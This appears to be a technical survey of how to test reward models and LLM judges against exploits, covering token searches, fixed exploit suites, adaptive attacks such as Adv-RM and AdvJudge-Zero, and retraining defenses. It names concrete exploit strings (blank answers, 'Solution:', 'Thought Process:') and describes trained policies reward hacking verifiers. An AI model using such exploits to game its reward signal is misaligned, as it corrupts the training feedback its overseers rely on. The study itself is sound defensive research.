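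If a search for higher scores ends with lower ones, it did worse than leaving the solution unchanged, which is a reason to doubt the search. The Qwen model scores a solution by its worst step, and Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because raising one step pushes others down. That may be so, but taking the minimum also makes the search harder for a reason unrelated to robustness. Suppose three steps score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The gradient shows only how to raise the 0.2, even though the 0.3 becomes the minimum as soon as the first step passes it. An attacker could instead search with a smooth approximation of the minimum, which takes every step into account. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of substitution wherever part of a model gives unhelpful gradients.

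The worst-step rule also helped the trained policy, because a response with a single harmless step has no worse step to lower its score. The fixed edits had already hinted at this weakness, since removing the question lowered the Qwen model's score by only 0.07 on average. An opening sentence that would suit any question is a natural way to exploit such a model.

The policy's success shows that the Qwen model is not robust in general, but it doesn't prove that the token search malfunctioned. The search had to keep the flawed steps and the policy didn't, so there may still be no inserted string that raises the model's score.

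The larger Skywork model partly resisted the token search, and Tiwari and colleagues infer that scale provides some defense, but they did not train a policy on its scores. Given the Qwen result, resistance to inserted tokens is a poor guide to what a policy would have learned. The larger Skywork model also hardly penalized the invented assumptions, which is another bad sign.

### Restating the checks for reward models

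Carlini and colleagues list simple checks that can expose a faulty attack. They wrote them for images, and some need changing for reward models.

One check is whether an attack's success rises with its budget, as it should, since the attacker needn't use all of it. For reward models, it is better to check the proxy score, because drawing more samples can make best-of-n select a good response over an exploit but can't lower the highest score. The token search failed this check on both 7B models, where the average score was lower with one inserted token than with none.

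Carlini and colleagues also advise doubling the number of iterations to see whether the attack improves. Attacks without gradients often need more than 100,000 queries, and they cite a case that needed a million gradient steps. They also say that ten or more random starting points have worked well. Tiwari and colleagues list 1,000 iterations and one random seed, so it isn't clear whether a longer search or a different start would have changed the result.

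Reinforcement learning can stall for reasons unrelated to the reward model's robustness. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* found that training raised the score more slowly when the reward model gave similar scores to the policy's different responses. An attack that stops after a fixed number of steps may then look weak because the scores gave it too little signal. In the extreme case, a verifier rejects everything the policy writes and training has nothing to reinforce. Suppose the policy produces an exploit once in 10,000 responses and training uses 64 responses per step. After 100 steps, there is still a 53 percent chance that the exploit has never come up. The measured success rate would then be zero, although sampling the exploit once might have led to 100 percent. Testers should therefore report how much the scores vary at the start of training, and continue training until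 the proxy score levels off.

For image classifiers, an attack with no limit on distortion should always succeed, because the attacker can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. This test doesn't carry over directly to reward models, because an exploit has to be a bad response, and a perfect reward model would have no exploits at any attack budget. A tester can still check the optimizer by dropping the requirement that the response be bad. The optimizer, now free to produce even an excellent answer, should beat the average proxy score of ordinary responses on nearly every prompt. If it doesn't, its failure to find exploits is very weak evidence that the reward model is robust.

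Real reward models are far from perfect, so the success rate under the full counting rule should approach 100 percent as the limits on effort and form are removed. A curve that levels off at 10 percent needs an explanation, such as an optimizer stuck on one kind of response. For unlimited attacks on images, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the distortion needed for success instead of the success rate. The equivalent for a reward model would be the median number of queries, or the KL divergence, at which the first exploit appears.

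Another check compares gradient attacks with blind search. An attacker who has the weights can do everything that an attacker with only the scores can do, so the gradient attack should do at least as well. In image research, when it does worse, the cause is usually gradient masking, where adversarial inputs still exist but the model's gradients are misleading. Carlini and colleagues suggest making a few hundred thousand random tries on each of about a hundred inputs and comparing the attacks on each input as well as on average. In text, gradients are an unreliable guide to replacing tokens even without any defense, so a gradient attack that does worse than random strings doesn't show that the reward model is unusual, and its low success rate isn't evidence that the model is robust.

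For a single inserted token, trying every possibility would show whether the reward model is robust or the attack is weak. The Qwen model's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so testing each one on the eight flawed solutions would take about 1.2 million queries and would certainly find the best. Tiwari and colleagues compared optimized tokens with random ones by measuring the volume under the score surface around each. For one token on the Qwen model, both volumes were 1.420, which suggests that the search found no improvement. For 100 tokens, the volume was 1.570 around the optimized string and 0.421 around a random one, so the search for the longer string did make progress. A plausible reading is that inserting 100 random tokens between the question and the solution lowers the score sharply, and the search recovered only part of the loss. Inserting 100 blank lines, or the question a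 second time, would be an easy test of this.

An attack can pass all these checks and still be weak. Carlini and colleagues say their list is neither necessary nor sufficient, and they expect that some completely ineffective defenses would pass every item.

### Trying the attack on a reward model known to be weak

A failed attack is more informative if the same attack works on reward models that are known to have exploits. Such a test is a positive control. Suppose a share π of reward models are weak, the attack exposes a weak one with probability *s*, and it never succeeds on a robust one. After a failed attack, the chance that the reward model is weak anyway is

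$$P(\text{weak}\mid\text{failure})=\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+1-\pi}$$

If half of all reward models are weak and an attack exposes 90 percent of those, a failed attack lowers the chance that a model is weak from 50 to 9 percent. If the attack exposes only 20 percent of them, a failed attack lowers it only to 44 percent, so the tester learns almost nothing.

One positive control isn't enough to estimate *s*, the probability that the attack works on a weak reward model. If the attack works on the only weak model tested, the lower end of the 95 percent interval for *s* is 2.5 percent. If it works on ten out of ten, the lower end is 69 percent. Even then, the estimate applies only to weaknesses like those in the controls, which may be easier to find than the ones in a new model.

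The token search of Tiwari and colleagues succeeded against the smaller Skywork model, which therefore serves as a positive control. It is a fairly close control for the larger Skywork model, because the two come from the same family, both use the last step's score, and both were attacked with tokens at the end of the solution. It is a much poorer control for the Qwen model, which is scored by its worst step. Tokens after the first error would have no effect on that model, so the researchers put them between the question and the solution. The success on Skywork shows that the search can work, but not that it works with this placement or with worst-step scoring.

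A tester could run two closer controls. The first would be to repeat the search on the Qwen model with the average of the step scores in place of the minimum. If the attack then succeeded, using the minimum had stopped it before. The second would be to fine-tune a copy of the model so that a certain phrase before the solution raises the score of every step, then see whether the search finds that phrase or another that works equally well. Carlini and colleagues recommend both attacking a version without the supposed defense and building models that are broken on purpose.

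A stronger attack on the same reward model can also show that the first one was weak. In Bukharin and colleagues' synthetic experiment, StyleAdv and RRM never succeeded against a reward model that Adv-RM broke on every test prompt. If the researchers had run only StyleAdv and RRM, the model would have looked perfectly robust.

In the same paper, the researchers added Adv-RM's exploits to the training data as rejected responses, trained a new reward model, attacked it and repeated the process. They stopped after two rounds because the attack no longer succeeded. The new reward model may have been robust by then, but the attack may also have failed because it depends on disagreement between two reward models. Adv-RM searches for responses that the target scores high and a second reward model scores low. Training the target to reject such responses should bring it closer to the second model,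 which leaves the attack less to find even if the two share other weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a defense with the attack used to train it probably overestimates the defense's robustness.

There is some independent evidence of real progress. In tests with real preference data, policies trained on the new reward models kept improving on the initial model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinarily trained reward models. This doesn't show how many exploits a different attacker would still find.

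### How strong is the attacker compared with the reward model?

In Bukharin and colleagues' experiments, Adv-RM's attackers all started from a language model with 8 billion parameters, yet they usually beat reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion. These results don't support distrusting a low success rate just because the attacker is smaller than the target.

One reason is that the exploits were simple. Repeating the prompt or leaving out punctuation doesn't take much ability, only a search that finds that it works. Also, against the 27B and 340B targets, the second reward model was the 70B Nemotron model, so a much larger model was guiding the 8B writer. An attacker's strength includes its training, its feedback and everything else it can use.

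In attacks on chatbots, the attacker's capability relative to the target's seems to matter. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. The researchers removed the attackers' safety training so that none would refuse to take part, then gave each attacker up to 25 tries to get the target to fulfill a harmful request. They measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target's capability exceeded the attacker's. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their capability, probably because of heavier safety training.

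These attackers had to persuade the target in a few tries, without training against it. Adv-RM trained on thousands of scores from its target, which may be why it could beat much larger models. The chatbot results probably apply better to exploits that depend on a convincing argument, such as a wrong answer with invented evidence. For those, a weak attacker's failure would be little evidence of what a stronger one could do.

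No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured attack success rates across a full grid of attacker and reward model capabilities. The closest work uses ordinary training instead of deliberate attacks, and some of it varies only the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that reward models with 160 million parameters consistently led to higher gold scores than ones with 70 million. Aouad and colleagues report that their scaling law held for reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Neither result measures robustness to attack, because a higher gold score after training may reflect better guidance as well as fewer exploits.

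Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the policy and the reward model one at a time. Their reward models are language models that read two stories and name the better one, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. A 32B model trained on Reddit votes supplied the gold ratings. With a 4B reasoning reward model, the gold rating of an 8B policy peaked at about step 130 and then declined. The rating of a 4B policy peaked at about step 320, and those of 0.6B and 1.7B policies were still near their best when the main record ended at about step 460. A tester who used only the smallest policy for 460 steps would have seen no sign of overoptimization, although the largest policy began to overoptimize against the same reward model within a third of that time.

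With the 4B reward model that gave its verdict directly, larger policies reached higher ratings, so the effect of policy size depends on the reward model. Raychev and colleagues don't claim to know why the larger policies declined earlier. The gold model also comes from the same family as the reward models and policies. When a different judge compared some of the resulting stories, it preferred those from the direct-verdict runs in only 42 of 80 cases, which neither confirms nor refutes the gold model's preference for them.

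In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found no such effect of policy size. They trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the checker had newly marked as met and measured the share, weighted by importance, that three stronger models unanimously rejected. This share started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points for all three sizes. With a stronger checker, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent for the 7B policy.

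GPT-4o-mini may be so easy to fool that even the smallest policy finds plenty of exploits, and extra capability adds little. A larger policy may also have satisfied more criteria in total, in which case an equal share would mean more exploits. The experiments with larger policies used only the weak checker, so they can't show whether a 32B policy would find exploits in GPT-OSS-120B that the 7B policy missed.

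## What does a fixed set of exploits show?

A static exploit suite is a fixed set of attack responses that a tester gives unchanged to every reward model. This saves a lot of effort, because the tester doesn't have to tune an attack to each model and then check that it works properly. The suite's success rate estimates how often a reward model fails on responses made in the same way as those in the suite. Like the success rate of any attack, it is also a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve. The gap between the two can vary between reward models, so a suite may rank them wrongly.

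### How testers build a suite

One method is to edit existing preference pairs. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) edits the pairs in RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some edits paraphrase the text, add typos or put everything in quotation marks. Others are specific to one subject, such as renaming the variables in a program. The attack succeeds if the reward model prefers the worse response after the edit. The model's error rate on the unedited pairs is the noise floor.

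Another method is to pair each good response with a flawed version. *HARVE* introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 such pairs in 13 subcategories. For 784 of them, two New York attorneys wrote or revised legal questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each answer to include one flaw, such as an invented court case or a reversed burden of proof, and three law students reviewed the results. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an older test of instruction following that is part of RewardBench.

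The tester already knows which response is worse, so scoring a new reward model takes no further judging. In the legal pairs, the flawed answers are only about 1 percent longer on average, so a preference for length can't explain many failures. But a single success rate combines flaws that are not equally serious. An invented case can make legal advice worthless, while heavier jargon, another subcategory, leaves the conclusion intact.

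A suite can also start from failures found by accident. Zhao and colleagues were training a language model with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge when the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, 94 percent of the model's answers consisted only of "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90 percent of all the answers. This led the researchers to their ten empty answers: a blank space, three punctuation marks, three English openings such as "Solution", and "Solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish.

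### Average and worst case

They tried the ten answers on a range of judges from 2024 and 2025, using five sets of questions with known answers. The table gives false-positive rates in percent for three of the sets. "Average" is the mean over the ten answers, and "worst" is the rate for the most successful one.

| Judge | Many subjects, average | Worst | MATH, average | Worst | AIME, average | Worst |
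|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 79.7 | 87.7 | 92.4 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 28.9 | 17.5 | 42.6 | 3.6 | 15.3 |
| Claude-4 | 0.7 | 4.1 | 25.6 | 57.7 | 28.2 | 56.2 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 26.7 | 13.8 | 66.8 | 14.7 | 87.0 |

Claude-4 looks nearly immune on the mixed questions, but on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, it accepted a blank space 57.7 percent of the time. GPT-4o is fooled more often than Claude-4 on the mixed questions but less often on both mathematics sets. A suite's result is therefore specific to its questions as well as its attack responses.

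The average also depends on which answers are in the list. On the mixed questions, GPT-4o accepted the blank space and punctuation marks 4.1 percent of the time and the three English openings 25.0 percent of the time. A list with more punctuation marks would have lowered GPT-4o's average and made it look safer.

The worst-case success rate is closer than the average to what would happen in training, because a policy that finds a reliable exploit can use it on every prompt. The average can be much lower than the worst case. On AIME problems, General-Verifier, a judge built for checking answers, accepted six of the ten answers at most 0.1 percent of the time, but it accepted "Thought process:" 87.0 percent of the time.

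For an attacker who can try all ten answers on each question, the worst case is only a lower limit, but the ten rates also set an upper one. If *f_j* is the false-positive rate for answer *j*, the share of questions on which at least one answer works satisfies

$$\max_j f_j \;\le\; f_{\text{any}} \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\ \sum_{j=1}^{10} f_j\Big)$$

The sum is ten times the average, so on the mixed questions the share is between 4.1 and about 7 percent for Claude-4 and between 28.9 and 100 percent for GPT-4o. To find the exact share, a tester needs the verdict on every answer to every question.

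### Training a judge to reject empty answers

Zhao and colleagues then built a more resistant judge, Master-RM. They started from a dataset of 160,000 answers that Qwen2.5-72B had marked right or wrong. For 20,000 of its questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only the first sentence and labelled it wrong. In a typical first sentence, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the solution must find the mode, the median and the average. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples.

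The table compares three versions of the 7B model on all five question sets. Other researchers had already built Multi-sub RM from the same 160,000 answers, without the truncated ones.

| Judge | Average (%) | Worst (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no judge training | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Multi-sub RM, 160,000 graded answers | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM, with 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1 | 2.9 |

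Most of the fall in the average came before truncated answers were added, although the untrained model also used a different prompt. The truncated answers helped most where exploits still worked. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, they cut the success rate of a blank space from 11.5 to 0.1 percent and that of a colon from 11.0 to 2.9 percent.

A judge could also get a perfect result on this suite by rejecting everything, so a suite of bad responses needs to be paired with a set of good ones. The smallest Qwen2.5 model had the lowest false-positive rate in its family, but its agreement with human verdicts was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.10, where 1 is perfect). Master-RM avoided this problem, and its 7B version had a kappa of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM.

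The researchers checked that none of the ten test strings appeared in the training data. The English openings still closely resemble the truncated sentences, since both begin a solution and then stop. The result for the blank space is stronger evidence of generalization, because a blank space looks nothing like a first sentence. *AdvJudge-Zero* adds some support. It reports a mean false-positive rate of 1 percent for the 7B Master-RM on a pool of strings found on other models.

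Testing more questions would add little. The MATH set has 5,000 questions, so a reported rate of 0.0 percent means the judge accepted a string at most twice. The suite has only ten strings, and several are variants of one another, so the results give little evidence about whether the judge would accept an unrelated string. The suite also contains no full-length wrong solutions, which are a more likely problem in practice. Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhao and colleagues tested Master-RM only offline. Nobody had trained a policy against it to see what exploits the policy would find.

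### Repairing a reward model with its own failures

RewardHackBench shows individual weaknesses more clearly, because each legal subcategory isolates one kind of flaw. A reward model that can't detect a flaw should prefer the good response about half the time. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B did so only 21.43 percent of the time on hedge stripping (the removal of words such as "likely"). With 70 pairs, the 95 percent interval runs from 13 to 32 percent, so this reward model favors answers without caveats rather than just overlooking that they are missing. Yet it correctly ranked every pair with a reversed burden of proof.

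The repair method, also called HARVE, uses such failures directly. The reward models in the test calculate a score as **w**·**h**, where **h** is the list of activations in the last layer and **w** is a fixed list of weights. For each of a model's three or four worst legal subcategories, the researchers take the "fooled" pairs, in which the flawed response scores higher. They average the difference in **h** between the flawed and the good response, which gives a direction in activation space for that kind of flaw. If *P* projects onto the space spanned by these directions, the new weights are

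$$\mathbf{w}_{\text{new}}=\mathbf{w}-\alpha P\mathbf{w}$$

Suppose there are two activations, **w** is (3, 4), and the flaw raises only the first. With α = 1, the new weights are (0, 4) and the flaw no longer affects the score. With α = 1.25, they are (−0.75, 4) and the flaw lowers the score. The researchers chose values from 1.10 to 2.50 for the eight reward models, all above 1, so the edit always penalizes whatever distinguished the flawed responses. This could also lower the score of a good answer that is rightly confident.

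On the targeted subcategories, the average success rate of the flawed responses fell from 37.7 to 13.8 percent, a drop of 24.0 points according to the paper's results table but 21.1 according to its text. On the other subcategories, the average improved by only one point. According to the text, all eight reward models improved there, but in the table three got worse.

The researchers used 157 pairs to choose the target subcategories and estimate the directions, another 79 to set α, and the remaining 967 to test the repair. The result therefore can't be due to memorization of particular test pairs, and it is strong given that some directions came from only three fooled pairs.

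However, GPT-5-mini wrote every flawed legal answer, so the directions may partly capture its rewriting style. One control would be to have GPT-5-mini rewrite the good answers without adding a flaw, then check whether the edited reward model penalizes the rewrites too. The average gain was only about 2.6 points on the 419 LLMBar pairs, which were produced by a different process. But those pairs also contain different flaws, so the smaller gain doesn't show how much GPT-5-mini's style contributed.

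The paper also reports gains on RM-Bench, a separate benchmark, but the researchers considered RM-Bench scores when choosing α, which makes that test less independent. They did not use the edited reward models in training or best-of-n, so the effect under optimization is unknown.

### Edits that should not change the ranking

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models on reWordBench. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always gives its answer in a box and the wrong one under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95 percent to 73 percent, apparently because it had been relying partly on the format. Among the seven reward models that score responses individually, the one that did best on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

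Some failures in this suite are not exploits. One edit adds the comment "# bad" after each line of a correct program and "# good" after each line of a wrong one. If the reward model then ranks the wrong program higher, the cause may be an unfairly low score for the correct program.

The researchers also tried to reduce the failures by training on paraphrases. For a response *y* with human score *s* and a paraphrase *y*′, they minimized

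$$\big(R(x,y)-s\big)^2+10\,\big(R(x,y)-R(x,y')\big)^2$$

The second term penalizes the reward model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table gives percent accuracy on the original and edited pairs.

| RewardBench subset | Standard training, original | Edited | With the penalty, original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
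| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

For the standard model on Chat, the success rate after the edits is 21.7 percent and the noise floor is 6.4 percent. Correcting for the noise floor with Abbott's formula gives a success rate of 16.3 percent.

The penalty made the drop in accuracy smaller in all four subsets, partly because accuracy started lower. Accuracy on the edited pairs is the better test, and it rose by three to four points in three subsets but fell in Safety. Most of the improvement came on edits that the model had not trained on, so the training generalized. When each reward model picked the best of 64 responses, or supplied such picks as training data, a language-model judge also preferred the results from the one with the penalty, in up to 59 percent of comparisons.

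### Why a fixed suite can mislead

The first problem is that a fixed set of exploits is biased against the judge it was collected from. Suppose two judges each accept 200 of 1,000 possible empty answers, and the two sets of 200 are unrelated. If a tester collects ten answers that fool the first judge, those answers will succeed every time against that judge and about 20 percent of the time against the other, although both are equally easy to exploit. Zhao and colleagues developed their suite from failures of Qwen2.5-72B, so its average rate of 66.8 percent for that judge may be too high relative to the others. This bias can't be the only reason for the high rates, since the rate for LLaMA3-70B was even higher, at 80.6 percent.

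Once a suite is public, developers may also train on its responses, deliberately or by collecting text that contains them, and use its results to choose between versions of a reward model. The LLMBar pairs in RewardHackBench were already public as part of RewardBench. A search for exact copies, like the one for Master-RM, doesn't catch close variants. Wu and colleagues describe the extreme case, a reward model that has memorized the benchmark and gets 100 percent of the original pairs right and none of the edited ones. Keeping some of the exploits private allows a direct check, because a much lower success rate on the public ones is a sign of leakage.

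Even without leakage, a suite becomes less informative as developers train against the weaknesses it contains. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, all ten empty answers have a success rate of 0.0 percent against both Multi-sub RM and Master-RM, so these results can't distinguish the two judges, whatever other weaknesses they have. A whole family of exploits may become uninformative in the same way, since Zhao and colleagues easily found more phrases like theirs that fooled GPT-4o, and a developer could generate thousands for training.

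Collected failures can also become outdated as the models writing the responses improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, used without reference answers, that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers at first but only 17 percent as the model writing them got stronger. A test set of the weaker model's wrong answers would make this verifier look much better than it is against the stronger model. Gupta and Joshi suspect that fixed tests understate how often a policy produces exploitable errors during training, but they found no study that had measured this directly.

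### What fixed suites are good for

None of these problems matters much when a developer compares successive versions of the same reward model. If the new version fails on exploits that the old one resisted, the developer can see exactly what got worse. In the tests of HARVE, the repaired 20B version of InternLM2-reward misranked nine more of the 193 LLMBar pairs with polished but flawed answers than the original did. An overall average would have hidden this behind the large gains elsewhere. Software developers call such a check a regression test. The suite has to stay the same from one version to the next, and the developer has to keep its contents out of training.

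Suites are also useful as a first screen because running them takes little compute. The test part of RewardHackBench requires 1,934 scores per reward model, while training the Adv-RM attacker took about 192 GPU-hours. If a judge accepts a blank space on most questions, it has already failed, and training an attacker would only confirm that. A reward model that passes the screen should still be tested with the stronger attack.

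Because every reward model scores the same responses, a tester can compare models pair by pair. On RewardHackBench, the two best models got 813 and 801 of 967 pairs right. If they disagreed on 12 pairs, all in favor of the first, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. If they disagreed on 200 pairs, split 106 to 94, the difference could easily be chance. The published averages don't distinguish these cases, so a suite's users should release the result for each pair. Suites also let researchers compare training methods on the same tests. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, used reWordBench to compare three methods on Gemma and Qwen models.

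How often a fixed set of responses fools a language-model judge also depends on the instructions around them. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, cut Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate on GSM8K from 87.6 percent to zero. Asking Qwen2.5-7B to reason step by step and taking a majority vote of five verdicts raised its rate on the same set from 12.8 to 87.6 percent. A tester should either use one prompt for all judges or test each with the prompt its developer will use in training, and should report which approach was used.

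## Why does an attack tuned to one reward model find more than borrowed exploits?

An adaptive attack is designed or optimized for the particular model under test. The term is common in research on image classifiers, where *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) uses it for attacks aimed at one specific defense. To attack a reward model this way, a tester can train a policy on its scores, search for strings that raise those scores, or study how the model calculates them and write exploits by hand. Each method can find a weakness that only this reward model has, which a fixed suite or an exploit borrowed from another reward model would reveal only by luck.

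### Why a fixed list gives only a lower bound

Let 𝒮 be the attacks in a fixed suite and 𝒜 all the attacks that the tester's rules allow. If 𝒜 contains everything in 𝒮, then

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{S}}\alpha(R,a)\;\le\;\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\alpha(R,a)$$

where α(*R*, *a*) is again the success rate of attack *a* on reward model *R*. The best of a large collection can't be worse than the best of one part of it. Both sides must use the same prompts, counting rule, judge and number of tries. The suite must also follow the rules set for the attacker. If the tester demands readable text but the suite contains scrambled tokens, the suite could beat every permitted attack.

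The inequality is about the best possible attack, and a real search may fall far short of it. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, for example, an automated search collected strings that made the language model Llama-3.2-3B, acting as a judge, accept wrong answers. For 69.3 percent of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, at least one of these strings worked. For 99.2 percent, at least one of the ten empty answers from Zhao and colleagues worked, even though nobody had tuned that fixed list to this judge.

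A tester can avoid this problem by giving the suite to the attacker, who tries the fixed responses first and then uses the best of them as starting points. If a success on any try counts, the combined attack can't do worse than the suite alone. It uses more tries, so the null attack needs the same number.

### What happened to defenses of image classifiers

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to show that a defense fails, while its designer has to show that no attack can succeed. They examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference, all presented as able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. Seven made gradients useless to the attacker, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

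One of the broken defenses cleaned each image before classifying it. The cleaning step had no usable gradient, so standard attacks failed. But a cleaned image looks much like the original, so Athalye and colleagues calculated gradients as if the cleaning step did nothing, while still running it to compute the classifier's output. These approximate gradients were accurate enough to reduce the classifier's accuracy under attack to zero. The change to the attack was small, but devising it required understanding the defense.

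Designers of defenses took the criticism seriously. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defenses tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined 13 recent defenses, almost all of which had passed such a test, and circumvented every one with improved attacks. One common fault was that the designers had borrowed an attack that broke an earlier defense and had not adapted it to their own.

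The researchers chose the 13 defenses to illustrate different ideas, so they were not a random sample. A defense counted as circumvented if attacks pushed its accuracy well below the published figure, even if not to zero. Athalye and colleagues did not dispute the claims of one defense, a form of training on adversarial images, which kept 47 percent accuracy under their attacks. So the history shows that designers' own tests usually overstated robustness, not that robustness is impossible. Work since 2025 has found much the same for defenses of language models.

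No single strategy would have broken all 13 defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. But most attacks on reward models are automatic. Adv-RM, an attacker that Bukharin and colleagues trained to make two reward models disagree, adapts its responses to each target but always uses the same kind of objective. Tramèr and colleagues warn that an attacker can perfectly maximize some objectives without succeeding. Adv-RM is a clear example, because it never succeeded without its score threshold.

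### Automated searches for strings that fool a judge

After finding their ten empty answers by hand, Zhao and colleagues searched for more automatically. They used a small language model to compare about 1.5 million short sentences and dictionary entries with three of their English answers, then randomly chose two of the five closest in meaning to each. They tested these six on GPT-4o. "Let's do this step by step" made the model accept a nonexistent solution on 50.0 percent of GSM8K questions, almost as often as the original phrase (53.6 percent). The six averaged 26.3 percent.

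This search never queries the judge, so it is not adaptive. It finds exploits similar to known ones and would not discover a new kind. Small differences in wording also mattered a lot. "Solution:" worked on 36.6 percent of GSM8K questions, while "The solution" worked on 7.6 percent.

The search in *AdvJudge-Zero* needs no known exploits. A judge that answers only yes or no assigns a number to each of the two words, and the higher number wins. The quantity of interest is the gap

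$$F = z_{\text{No}} - z_{\text{Yes}}$$

which is positive when the judge rejects a response. For each of 50 sample questions, the search asks the judge model itself which words would be likely to follow at the place where a solution belongs. It builds strings of one to seven tokens from the most likely continuations, puts each into the full judging prompt as the entire response, and keeps those that make *F* negative. Strings that work on many questions rank highest. Because they come from a language model's own predictions, a policy in training could plausibly write them too.

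The researchers ran this search on six general-purpose judges with four sets of questions. In 22 of the 24 combinations, at least one string worked on more than 90 percent of questions. The ten strings of Zhao and colleagues averaged 54 to 72 percent on three of the sets and 96.5 percent on GSM8K. But the search could use every string it had found, which for one combination was 936. Part of its advantage therefore comes from having up to about 90 times as many tries, and the comparison doesn't show how much. When the string was added after a wrong solution instead of replacing it, the rates on the general-purpose judges fell to at most 27.5 percent.

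Zhao and colleagues trained the judge Master-RM to reject empty answers, and it accepted almost none of the original ten. On 2.3 to 9.6 percent of questions, depending on the set, it accepted at least one string from the much larger pool found on the general-purpose judges. None of the strings worked when added to a wrong solution. These exploits were still borrowed, because the researchers did not run the search on Master-RM itself, so its success rate under an attack tuned to it remains unknown.

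The borrowed strings fooled another specialized judge, General-Verifier, on at most 3.8 percent of questions in any set, which would make it the most robust judge in the test by that measure. The researchers then trained a policy with General-Verifier's verdicts as the reward, and all five runs collapsed, producing many wrong outputs that the verifier accepted. The policy had learned to write cut-off solutions with no final answer. While scoring them, the verifier generated the missing answer and then approved it. A list of short strings would not have revealed this weakness, because it appears only when the response looks like the beginning of a real solution.

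General-Verifier's low rate on borrowed strings is doubtful for another reason. Zhao and colleagues found that a blank space fooled it on 66.8 percent of questions in the MATH set, while *AdvJudge-Zero* reports zero on MATH for all ten of the same strings. The two tests must have run the verifier differently, perhaps with different instructions around the response. A borrowed exploit may fail because of a difference like this, while an attack tuned to the judge as it is used would adjust to it.

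### Adv-RM's exploits on other reward models

Adv-RM exploited a different weakness in each leading reward model: repeated prompts in the Skywork model, gibberish inside long texts in the 70B Nemotron model, and missing punctuation in the 340B Nemotron model. Bukharin and colleagues tried exploits of one model on the others and found some weak transfer involving the Skywork model, but none between the two Nemotron models.

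The design of the attack explains part of this result. The 70B Nemotron was the second reward model in the attacks on the other two, so training steered the attacker away from anything that would also fool the 70B model. The attack on the 70B model used a different second model, so its lack of transfer to the 340B model is better evidence of separate weaknesses.

A tester who tried only the exploits borrowed from the 340B model would have wrongly concluded that the 70B model was safe, even though human raters confirmed 83 percent of the attacks tuned to it.

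### Retraining against one attacker

The Adv-RM attack stopped working after Bukharin and colleagues retrained a reward model on the attack's exploits for two rounds. But the success rate of one attack is only a lower bound on how vulnerable a model is, so this result doesn't rule out weaknesses that other attackers could find. In work on images, Tramèr and colleagues found that defenses combining a new idea with training on a weak attack were often less robust than defenses trained on a strong attack alone.

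*AdvJudge-Zero* shows how large the difference can be. The researchers retrained Omni-Judge, a Llama 3-based model that judges mathematics answers, with strings that the search had found on other Llama models. They then tested it on all 265 of those strings and on 572 strings found on models from other families. The table gives the percentage of questions on which at least one string worked.

| Strings used in retraining | 265 strings from Llama models | 572 strings from other families |
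|---|---|---|
| None | 99.08 | 30.42 |
| The ten that worked on the most questions | 1.25 | 98.17 |
| All 265, without balancing | 0.00 | 32.25 |
| All 265, balanced across nine types | 0.17 | 10.00 |
| Ten, covering all nine types | 0.08 | 3.99 |

Retraining on the ten most successful strings nearly eliminated the first kind of attack but raised the success rate of the second from 30 to 98 percent. The retrained judges accepted every correct answer in the test, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. Each row comes from a single training run, and another run might give a less extreme figure. The pattern is still plausible, because the most successful Llama strings mostly resembled the markup around chat messages, while many of the others imitated the heading above the reference answer, so a judge retrained on the most successful strings had seen few imitated headings.

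The researchers also repeated the search on the version trained with all 265 strings in balance. It succeeded in none of 50 cases, but on 12.25 percent of questions, at least one of 3,954 new strings collected from two other models worked. The borrowed strings did better because this search had always worked poorly against Omni-Judge. Before retraining, it had produced 526 candidates, but 491 of them contained the correct answer and so deserved to pass. Each of the other 35 worked on only one question.

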